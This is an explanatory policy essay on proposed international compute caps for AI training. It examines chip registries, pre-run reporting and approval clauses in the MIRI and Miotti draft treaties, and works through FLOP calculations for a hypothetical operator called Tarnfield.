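# Reporting training runs and other work at registered AI clusters under an international compute cap

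## How a compute cap, a cluster registry and a report fit together

A compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Several groups of researchers want states to adopt one by treaty, because they expect models trained with far more computation to bring catastrophic risks. Their proposals usually pair the cap with an international registry of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large models. A company with enough of these chips in one cluster would have to register the cluster. It would also have to report to an international body on the work the chips do, because a list of chips does not show whether anyone has used them to exceed the cap.

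No international compute cap is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text of a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The United States and China have so far made softer commitments, none of which, as reported, limits training compute. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). At their Shenzhen summit that November, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for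 AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### One operator, three kinds of work

Suppose a company called Tarnfield owns 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one building and has entered them in the registry. Its mix of work is ordinary. It uses 1,200 chips to serve a chatbot to customers and 300 to adapt existing models for business clients. The other 500 are idle, and Tarnfield wants to spend the next thirty days training a new model on them.

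A current AI model consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is a computation that changes those numbers. Scher and colleagues define the term broadly to include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a developer sets the parameters from scratch using a very large body of data. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on a client's documents or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, and it does not change the parameters.

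Tarnfield is therefore doing inference when it runs its chatbot, post-training when it works for clients, and pre-training in its new project. A compute cap applies to the last two. All three use identical chips, and Tarnfield could move any chip from one job to another within a day.

### Counting the computation

Most proposals measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Its top speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so in a week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A cap on training limits the total number of operations, while a rule about which clusters must be registered depends on speed,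 because it concerns what the chips could do, however their owner uses them.

One identity connects the two quantities:

**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a public database of AI models, puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two standard ways to estimate training compute, one of which is the same formula.

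Training Tarnfield's new model on 500 H100 chips for thirty days at 40% utilisation would take about 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and thirty days are 2.59 million seconds, so the total is 500 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶. At 30% utilisation it would be 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 6.4 × 10²³. The number of chips and the length of the run are easy to state in advance, but utilisation is partly a forecast.

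Outsiders already use the identity to estimate the compute behind training runs from limited published information. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developers reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI looked up the chip's peak speed, assumed the number format and a utilisation of 30%, and arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Two of these four inputs were assumed, and a treaty could replace them with declared figures.

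A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the chips. For the common type of language model that uses every parameter at every step, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If Tarnfield plans a model of 20 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens, the estimate is 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure from the chips. A wide gap between the two figures would give an inspector a reason to ask questions before the run began, though agreement does not prove that Tarnfield is being honest about its plan.

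### Why proposals count compute

The drafters of these treaties worry about what a model can do, and the amount of computation used to train it is only an indirect measure of that. Scher and colleagues say that they would rather limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Waiting until after training is risky because, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, people can then copy the model's parameters without detection and run it on far more modest hardware. A limit that applies before training needs a quantity that operators can estimate beforehand, such as compute.

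Heim and Koessler give several more reasons for using training compute as the measure. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error, and lower error tends to come with greater capability. An operator who evades a threshold by using less compute will generally get a weaker model. Cloud companies and other outside parties can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets. Large runs are expensive, so the rules mainly burden rich developers. The European Commission gives a more practical reason, which is that training compute combines the size of the model and the number of training examples in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission's passage appears in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

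Compute is still a crude measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute, which is a step further removed, as "a very imperfect proxy". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as those that needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold.

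Heim and Koessler conclude from these weaknesses that compute should serve as an initial filter. Crossing a threshold should bring a model to a regulator's attention, and closer tests should then determine what precautions its developer must take. A treaty cap is stricter because it prohibits training runs above the limit, whatever the resulting models would have been like. Scher and colleagues accept this bluntness for the sake of caution. They would let the international body adjust the limits and grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology, and they would restrict research into better training methods to keep the cap effective.

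Most of this argument supports a lower, monitored threshold better than it supports the cap. Several drafts include such a threshold, an amount of training compute above which an operator must report a run and may have to accept supervision. Because compute is an imperfect proxy, either limit could catch a harmless project, but the monitored threshold would only bring it paperwork and delay, while the cap would stop it. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Tarnfield's new model would fall between the two, so the company could train it only after reporting the plan and obtaining consent.

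Proposals also differ on which computation counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers also fine-tune models so often that re-measuring compute each time seemed impractical to them. They acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Those figures describe practice in 2024. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs in their own right, and the European Commission's guidelines add their compute to a model's cumulative total.

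### Four things a treaty might record

A treaty body checking whether Tarnfield had kept to the rules could ask about the chips Tarnfield owns, its planned work, its current work, or its completed work. Each answer fills in a different part of the identity, and the registry covers only the chips.

| What the treaty records | Tarnfield's answer | Where the answer would sit | What it contributes to the identity |
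|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (chips owned) | 2,000 H100s at one address | Registry | Number of chips and their peak FLOP/s |
| Intended use (work planned) | 500 chips for thirty days on a model of 20 billion parameters | Report before the run | A forecast of all four terms |
| Current use (work under way) | Which chips are serving, fine-tuning or pre-training today | Declarations during the work, with monitoring | Chips and utilisation at that time, and whether the work is training at all |
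| Past use (work completed) | What the finished run consumed | Records kept after the run | The final total |

Scher and colleagues' draft covers these matters in separate articles. One creates the register of clusters, and another requires a report before any large training run. A third covers on-site verification, in which operators may have to declare their workloads and inspectors may re-run some of them to check the declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The proposals overlap more on listing chips than on how to account for their use. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reporting of compute use, four include approval of training runs by an authority, and three include re-running declared work.

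Tarnfield's registry entry supplies two terms of the identity, the number of chips and their peak speed. It doesn't give utilisation, running time or the purpose of the work. If all 2,000 chips served the chatbot for thirty days, the company's training compute would be zero. If all of them trained one model for that period at 40% utilisation, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the planned run and above the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The registry entry would be accurate in both cases. Under the actual division of chips, the 1,200 serving the chatbot would perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the month at the same utilisation. That is more than twice as much as the new training run, but none of that would count as training compute.

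The registry gives inspectors a total against which to check the reports. Over thirty days, Tarnfield's 2,000 chips have 1.44 million chip-hours available (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). If the company declares 864,000 for the chatbot, 216,000 for fine-tuning and 360,000 for the new model, its report matches that total. If it had declared only the first two, an inspector could ask whether the other 360,000 chip-hours had really gone unused. This check works only if the registry is complete. Finding undeclared chips is a separate task, for which the proposals rely on means such as satellite surveillance and whistleblowers.

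An account can also be false even when its figures add up. Tarnfield could enter the 360,000 chip-hours of its new run as chatbot work, and the total would still be 1.44 million. This would be hidden training, which means training on a registered cluster that the operator declares as something else or does not declare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives a reason to expect hidden training on registered clusters. An organisation could try out forbidden methods on a small secret cluster, but large-scale training needs a great many chips, and under a treaty most of the world's large clusters would be known and monitored.

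A reporting system has to deal with what Shavit calls a "covert adversary", an operator that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Such an operator will file its reports on time and make sure its figures add up, so an inspector needs evidence that the operator cannot fabricate to match its declaration. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the parameters they hold in memory, and that developers keep a transcript of each training run. An inspector could then check whether the declared training would have produced the parameters found on the chips.

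## What published draft agreements require of registered clusters

Few advocates of a compute cap have drafted it as treaty clauses. The fullest text is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons for them and on precedents from arms control. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) predates both versions, is much shorter, and takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

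All three drafts bind states. A company such as Tarnfield, the imaginary operator with 2,000 H100 chips, would have duties only under the laws its government passed to carry out the treaty, and its filings would reach the international body through that government. Scher and colleagues call this body the Coalition Technical Body and place it under an Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the body's decisions.

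The table compares the main clauses. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (earlier version) | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run, 10²³ for post-training | Same | 10²⁴ FLOP, covering possession and use as well as development |
| Lower threshold | 10²² FLOP | Same | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Reporting duty | State reports each run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with code, data and a FLOP estimate | Same, except that staff get supervised access to the data | No report on individual runs |
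| Registry content | Location, type, number, serial numbers and interconnects of chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Same | Amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware |
| Inspection right | Continuous on-site checks; inspections of suspected sites if the whole Executive Council agrees | Continuous on-site checks; inspections of suspected sites by majority vote of a 15-member council | States promise to negotiate a protocol |
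| Exemptions | Technical body may make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses, subject to veto | Similar, but by two-thirds vote of the council | None |

Other proposals outline similar arrangements. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests national rules could include usage reports from data centres and approvals before training. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor those rules, and a separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger oversight and audits. A network of AI safety institutes could then pause development, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an online post about the proposal.

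### Which training runs the drafts prohibit

Scher and colleagues also set a cap on post-training of 10²³ FLOP, lower than the general cap, with older models in mind. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. A treaty could not realistically stop people from running the copies they have, but it could stop them from improving those copies with a great deal of further training. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

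The wording is broader than this purpose requires. Article II defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, so the lower cap seems to apply to new models too. Each cap applies to a single run, and Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

Tarnfield's obligations would then depend on what counts as one run. Its 300 fine-tuning chips perform about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in thirty days at 40% utilisation. If one client used all of that for a single job, the job would exceed the post-training cap. If ten clients shared the chips equally, each job would take 3.1 × 10²² FLOP and need approval. With forty clients, each job would stay below 10²² FLOP and Tarnfield would have nothing to report.

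Miotti's treaty sets the same limit but covers more, prohibiting the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Suppose Tarnfield's chatbot runs on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The company would have to shut the chatbot down under Miotti's treaty but could keep running it under the 2025 draft, which lets people continue using models that existed before the agreement. Inspectors enforcing Miotti's treaty would need to find out which model a cluster is serving, whereas under the 2025 draft they would mainly need to know whether it is training one.

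The two texts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers and gives no rule for converting operations in the shorter formats that developers now use for much of their training. Scher and colleagues count the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so an operator cannot lower its total by switching to shorter numbers.

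The 2025 draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article XII allows states to respond to such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military force. The accused state has five days to explain itself under the dispute procedure. The draft sets no margin for honest error, although the FLOP figure a state files before a run is only an estimate.

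### What goes on the register

Under the 2025 draft, states must register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work together, or if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would need to be registered. Smaller sets of chips can stay outside the system as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster, rotates them among sites to evade monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

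The first register is due within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, and an updated one at least every 90 days after that. For each cluster, the state lists the chips' location, type and number, any serial numbers or other identifiers, and the interconnects, which are the links that carry data between chips. The links matter because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. The state does not have to list the owner's name or what the owner uses the chips for.

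Rules on transfers are meant to keep the register accurate between filings. If Tarnfield sold 200 chips to a firm in another city, its government would have to notify the international body at least 14 days ahead. The body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip stays on the register as a working one until the body has arranged for someone to certify that the chip was destroyed. Otherwise an operator could write off working chips as scrap.

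Within the same 120 days, states must also gather their registered clusters into declared facilities, few enough for inspectors to cover. The draft suggests that each cluster be reachable within 12 hours from an international airport. Owners keep their chips but may have to move them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if they can accommodate the monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 might have to move into larger data centres, and their owners would use them remotely. Tarnfield's 2,000 chips fall between these two classes.

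Scher and colleagues also consider a staged timetable. States might declare and consolidate data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next thirty days, and smaller ones later. This would give intelligence services time to build up their detection capacity, but it would also give states longer to hide chips.

Miotti's draft sets no deadline and no minimum size, and its definition of "advanced hardware" does little to narrow the duty. The definition covers powerful chips that can be used to build an AI system above 10²¹ FLOP, however long that takes. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At 40% utilisation, a home graphics card with a tenth of an H100's speed would reach 10²¹ FLOP in under ten months. Ordinary gaming computers might therefore count as advanced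 hardware, and the scope of the duty would depend entirely on what states considered a large concentration.

### What a state reports about a planned run

The 2025 draft requires a report before any training run above 10²² FLOP, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. The run may start only after inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing. Staff of the international body examine the data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure channel, and inspectors may not take away storage devices or data. The body also agrees in advance to a set of small changes the operator may make during training. During the run, the body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities.

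This report gives the total compute but need not give the number of chips, the running time or the utilisation, which an inspector could use to recalculate the total. Inspectors could use the code and data to estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of text instead, and the body may request further documents. But a state could meet the minimum requirements without identifying which of its registered chips would do the work, which would leave inspectors with no direct way to match the report to the register.

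Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only training methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved methods that the international body would maintain. The earlier version of the draft had no such list. The list would help stop better training methods from eroding the cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers could keep using algorithms that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would treat a newer algorithm as a sign that someone had broken the draft's separate ban on research into more capable AI.

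Nobody has yet written the list of permitted methods, and it might have to be very long because the draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models includes model design, data selection and the way developers divide work among chips. If an engineer at Tarnfield found a more efficient way to spread training across 500 chips, the company could not use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the body had added it to the list. The list does not apply below that threshold, although the research ban still might.

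Miotti relies on national regulation instead. Anyone who develops or uses a system above 10²¹ FLOP must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. Tarnfield's 500 chips would pass that threshold in about an hour and a half, so the duty would cover many routine jobs. The draft does not require a developer to show any of this before training starts.

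### Checks on chips in use

Article VII of the 2025 draft requires states to accept continuous on-site verification at registered clusters. Besides declared workloads and re-runs, the methods may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and on-chip mechanisms.

The body chooses which of these methods to use, if any, and can change its choice, so an operator has no duty to declare its workloads until the body imposes one. Article VII does not specify the format or frequency of declarations, or how much of the declared work inspectors should re-run. The body could ask Tarnfield for one line every three months or for an hourly log of every chip. Either would satisfy the article, but only the log would give inspectors much chance of noticing a short period of hidden training.

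The article is much firmer about what happens when verification falls short. If the body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance about a set of chips, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation. Inspectors or other approved checks must then confirm that the chips stay off. Tarnfield could therefore lose the use of its chatbot chips because the checking technology was immature. This could happen soon after the treaty takes effect, because Scher and colleagues expect current remote monitoring tools to contain security holes. They think that until better tools exist, chips would probably need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown.

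The body may also impose milder restrictions on the speed of the connections between chips, the rate at which the chips calculate or the number formats they use. With slow enough connections, a cluster could still serve a finished model but could not practically train a new one.

Military and intelligence data centres could be treated differently, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept, though other states might see it as unfair. This arrangement also weakens inspection where other evidence is scarce. In arguing for whistleblower protections, Scher and colleagues note that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities.

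The draft provides for challenge inspections when a violation is suspected. The state concerned must give access within 24 hours, and at most 20 such inspections a year may take place on any one state's territory. Each needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council, in which no state had a veto. The later draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects, for use in their own verification.

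### Details left for later

Scher and colleagues leave several matters to unwritten annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the procedure for destroying chips, the methods for monitoring chip factories and how the body would monitor an approved training run. The missing definition matters most for the register. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they rely on total computing capacity instead. A state must register any set of chips that could run or train AI models and exceeds the limit. They give "every supercomputer" as an example, which would include one used only to forecast the weather.

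The earlier version anticipates gaps of this kind. It describes its numerical limits as best guesses that need further study, and notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain the details of inspections, which each country settled with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaving such details for later is a sensible way to draft a treaty, but it makes the reporting system hard to assess because much of its strength would depend on the unwritten parts.

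Miotti's draft leaves much more to negotiation. States would still have to create the international agency, agree on an inspection protocol and decide how to enforce the cap. But the draft requires each state to develop and test a plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap.

### Reasons for the limits, and objections to them

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws cannot provide the answer, because researchers have no reliable way to translate a model's prediction error into real-world abilities, and because the laws hold only if training methods and data quality stay the same. MIRI therefore describes the cap as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The cap is below the compute used to train some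 strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This margin is meant to leave room for progress during the one or two years MIRI imagines would pass before the treaty took effect. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

The monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that scale have so far seemed harmless. Supervision above the threshold would also let the international body test the models from approved runs, see whether the same amount of compute was producing more capable models than before, and adjust the limits.

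The registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents fits these thresholds, since a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the cap. It is harder to justify as enforceable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that nobody could reliably monitor clusters of 16, which it elsewhere compares to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. For the smallest clusters, the register would depend heavily on honest reporting, sales records and whistleblowers.

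For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), researchers asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements and also held a public consultation. Participants generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

One objection to these caps is that they are too low. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI, and the institute does not consider the frontier models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. Existing laws also set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. MIRI replies that a cap set too low would forgo a great deal of value, while one set too high could allow an irreversible catastrophe. Scher and colleagues add that arms treaties have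 set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. These arguments support a margin of safety but do not show how wide it should be, so someone who accepted them could still prefer a cap of 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

The limits could also be too high. A single H100 performs 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. If someone discovered a way to train a dangerous model with that little compute, the run would fall far below the threshold for monitoring, and the chip would not need to be registered. The 2025 draft relies on its research ban to prevent such a discovery.

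Any fixed threshold will also become outdated as training methods improve. MIRI reports that, in more recent data, these methods appear to improve much faster than the threefold yearly rate the draft assumes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that a threshold needs a way to update it, and an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for a procedure to lower thresholds as algorithms improve. Miotti provides for a review at least once a year. In the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by refusing consent. Under the earlier version, a majority of the council could make the change permanent.

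A lower cap would not address risks from models that already exist. Scher and colleagues let people keep running these models because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. MIRI has since cited anecdotal evidence that AI is beginning to speed up AI development significantly inside companies. Scher and colleagues accept that if models could automate a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive monitoring.

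Critics have also complained that the 2025 draft has no exit plan. In *New report*, an online discussion of the draft, one participant replied that the governing body could change the rules once people produced credible safety cases (structured arguments that a particular system is safe). Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of proven success in making AI systems act as their developers intend, but the draft's revision clauses do not include them. Miotti's treaty text, by contrast, lets the international agency lift the cap if it obtains compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

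## Advance notice or prior approval of large training runs

A treaty could let operators begin a large training run once they have reported it (advance notification) or make them wait until the international body or its inspectors agree (prior approval). MIRI has published two versions of its clause on training runs. Both require prior approval, but the version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a run go ahead if the international body has not responded within thirty days. Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, a run may not go ahead until American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, have approved it in writing.

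### One run under both clauses

Tarnfield's planned model would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the cap, so either version would allow it with consent. Its government provides nearly the same things under both versions: code, data access and an estimate of the compute. Unless the body asks, the company need not state what it expects the model to be able to do or how it will test the model. Belfield would have developers include this information in a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, similar to the safety cases that nuclear power plants need.

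Suppose the filing goes in on 1 March. Under the book version, Tarnfield could start on 31 March if it had heard nothing, and finish at the end of April. The body can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time. It can give such notice as often as it likes, although the state may appeal to the body's director or the Executive Council against excessive delay. The only ground for refusal named in the clause is insufficient access to the data.

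The 2025 draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, who check that the code uses only methods on the whitelist. Either side may withhold approval or demand changes to the plan. The clause provides no appeal of its own, so a government that objected would have to use the treaty's general dispute procedure. In the meantime, Tarnfield could use its 500 chips for other work, such as serving the chatbot. But the company wanted them for training, and they cost about $16 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

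During the run, the operator must report any of the pre-approved small changes it makes. Nobody has drawn up a list of these changes, and some that look minor to an engineer would matter a lot to an inspector. For example, Tarnfield might want to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), this doubles an H100's peak speed, from 990 to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. If the company kept the same utilisation and still trained for thirty days, it would perform just over 10²⁴ FLOP and break the cap. Neither clause has a procedure for approving an unlisted change once training has begun, so Tarnfield might have to stop and ask, or carry on with a setting that its engineers knew to be wrong.

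If the body wanted a checkpoint for every 10²³ FLOP, Tarnfield would hand over a copy of the model about every six days. A pause order lasts until the body considers the run safe to continue. It can cover a whole class of runs, so Tarnfield might have to stop its run because of something inspectors found in another company's model. Neither version defines the worrying capabilities that would justify a pause or limits how long a pause may last.

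By the end of a run, the body would have the code, the compute estimate, notices of any changes and any checkpoints it had requested, which could include the finished model. Neither version requires the operator to report how much compute the run actually used. The unwritten annex on monitoring could add this requirement, and probably should. Without a final figure, the body could not check the estimate against the compute used or learn how far off honest estimates usually are.

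### Runs that outgrow their estimate

A forecast can be wrong about a run's length or its total compute, depending on what the operator holds fixed. If Tarnfield fixes the size of its model and the amount of text, poor utilisation lengthens the run but leaves its total FLOP unchanged. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student report on Epoch AI's database, lists utilisation figures for 61 models, ranging from 17% to 56%. Across that range, Tarnfield's run would last from three to ten weeks. If the company instead fixes the run at thirty days, the total could be anything from 2.2 × 10²³ to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

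Even the highest of these totals is below the cap. At 40% utilisation, the 500 chips would need 58 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An accidental breach is therefore unlikely at this scale unless the developer changes the plan, for instance by doubling the training text because the model is still improving. An inspector who knew the number of chips could work out the earliest date the run might cross the cap and return before then.

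Under both versions, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and only the body can allow it to resume. This rule plainly covers an undeclared run, but it is less clear whether it covers a run that the body approved at 5 × 10²³ FLOP and that has reached 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Small jobs have a different problem if they use more compute than planned. If Tarnfield expects to use 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune a client's model, it has nothing to file, but a 12% overrun would take the job past the monitored threshold. The company would then have to stop partway through and wait for consent. A cautious operator would avoid this by filing for any job expected to come close to the threshold, which would give reviewers more to read.

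### Runs filed in parts

An operator could also divide one run into several and file them separately, or make each part too small to require filing. Tarnfield could split its run into 52 parts of less than 10²² FLOP each. The 2025 draft has no rule for adding the parts together, though some of its definitions help. It counts a large-scale hyperparameter search, in which a developer trains many trial versions to find good settings, as a training run. Inspectors could also refuse the second half of Tarnfield's run if they regarded it as post-training, because it would exceed the lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. The company could answer that pre-training was not finished, and the draft does not settle the question.

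Counting compute cumulatively for each model, as the European Commission's guidelines do, would remove most of the incentive to divide a run. Each filing would identify the starting model and the compute already used on it. Inspectors would still need evidence that training had actually started from that model.

### Notification as a first step

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept prior approval at once. They sketch a six-stage path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the second stage, the United States and China notify each other before major training runs and deployments that exceed agreed thresholds. Each year, the two countries also confidentially disclose the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not algorithms or model parameters. Binding limits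 and tests of verification come in the third stage, and the full agreement in the fourth.

This early exchange is meant to keep either country from mistaking the other's rapid progress for preparation for an attack. Notices can serve that purpose even if nobody has the power to stop a run, but they provide very little enforcement. If the agreed threshold were low enough to include Tarnfield's run, China would learn of it in advance but could only ask questions or protest. The thirty days of training could begin and end between two annual disclosures.

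Belfield describes a similar progression within countries. Companies first notify their government of planned frontier runs, then submit risk assessments, and may eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Under this scheme, even at the notification stage, regulators should halt a run that skipped the required notice and may penalise the laboratory and the data centre. Regulators can therefore act on the notices they receive, unlike a foreign government in MIRI's second stage.

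### What consent adds to notice

Notice helps prevent a violation only if it arrives early enough for somebody to respond. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the cap in about three days, and one of 100,000 in about seven hours. If the operator of the larger cluster sent notice only as the run started, the run could pass the cap before an inspector could get there. A notification rule would therefore need a fixed waiting period before the run starts, and the notice would have to include the number of chips so that the recipient knew how quickly to act. Prior approval avoids this timing problem because the run cannot start until it is approved.

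Approval is less helpful for judging whether a model will be dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so reviewers would mostly check the compute estimate, the methods and the data. Signs of danger would show up later, in the checkpoints. If a treaty combined simple notification with checkpoints and pause orders, the body would see those signs as early as it would under approval. Approval does add a chance to catch a submitted plan that would break the rules. Most such plans would be honest mistakes, since an operator who meant to break the cap would be unlikely to reveal it in the plan.

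The two-inspector rule also has a political purpose, which is to give each government first-hand assurance from its own official so that it does not have to trust an international one. But it also lets either government block any run above 10²² FLOP, at home or abroad, without giving a reason. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes a dataset of 81 models above 10²³ FLOP, which suggests whose runs these would be. American organisations developed 43 of the models, Chinese organisations developed 19, and the other 19 came from other countries or from multinational teams. Fear of retaliation might keep the two governments from refusing runs arbitrarily, but on those figures American developers would have more to lose from mutual blocking. A developer in South Korea or France would need the consent of two foreign governments, neither of which would have much fear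 of retaliation from the developer's own government.

The book version spreads this power more widely. An inspector from one rival state cannot stop a run alone, and a state can appeal a delay. Still, an agency under pressure from a powerful member could keep extending its review, and the appeal might take longer than the run itself would.

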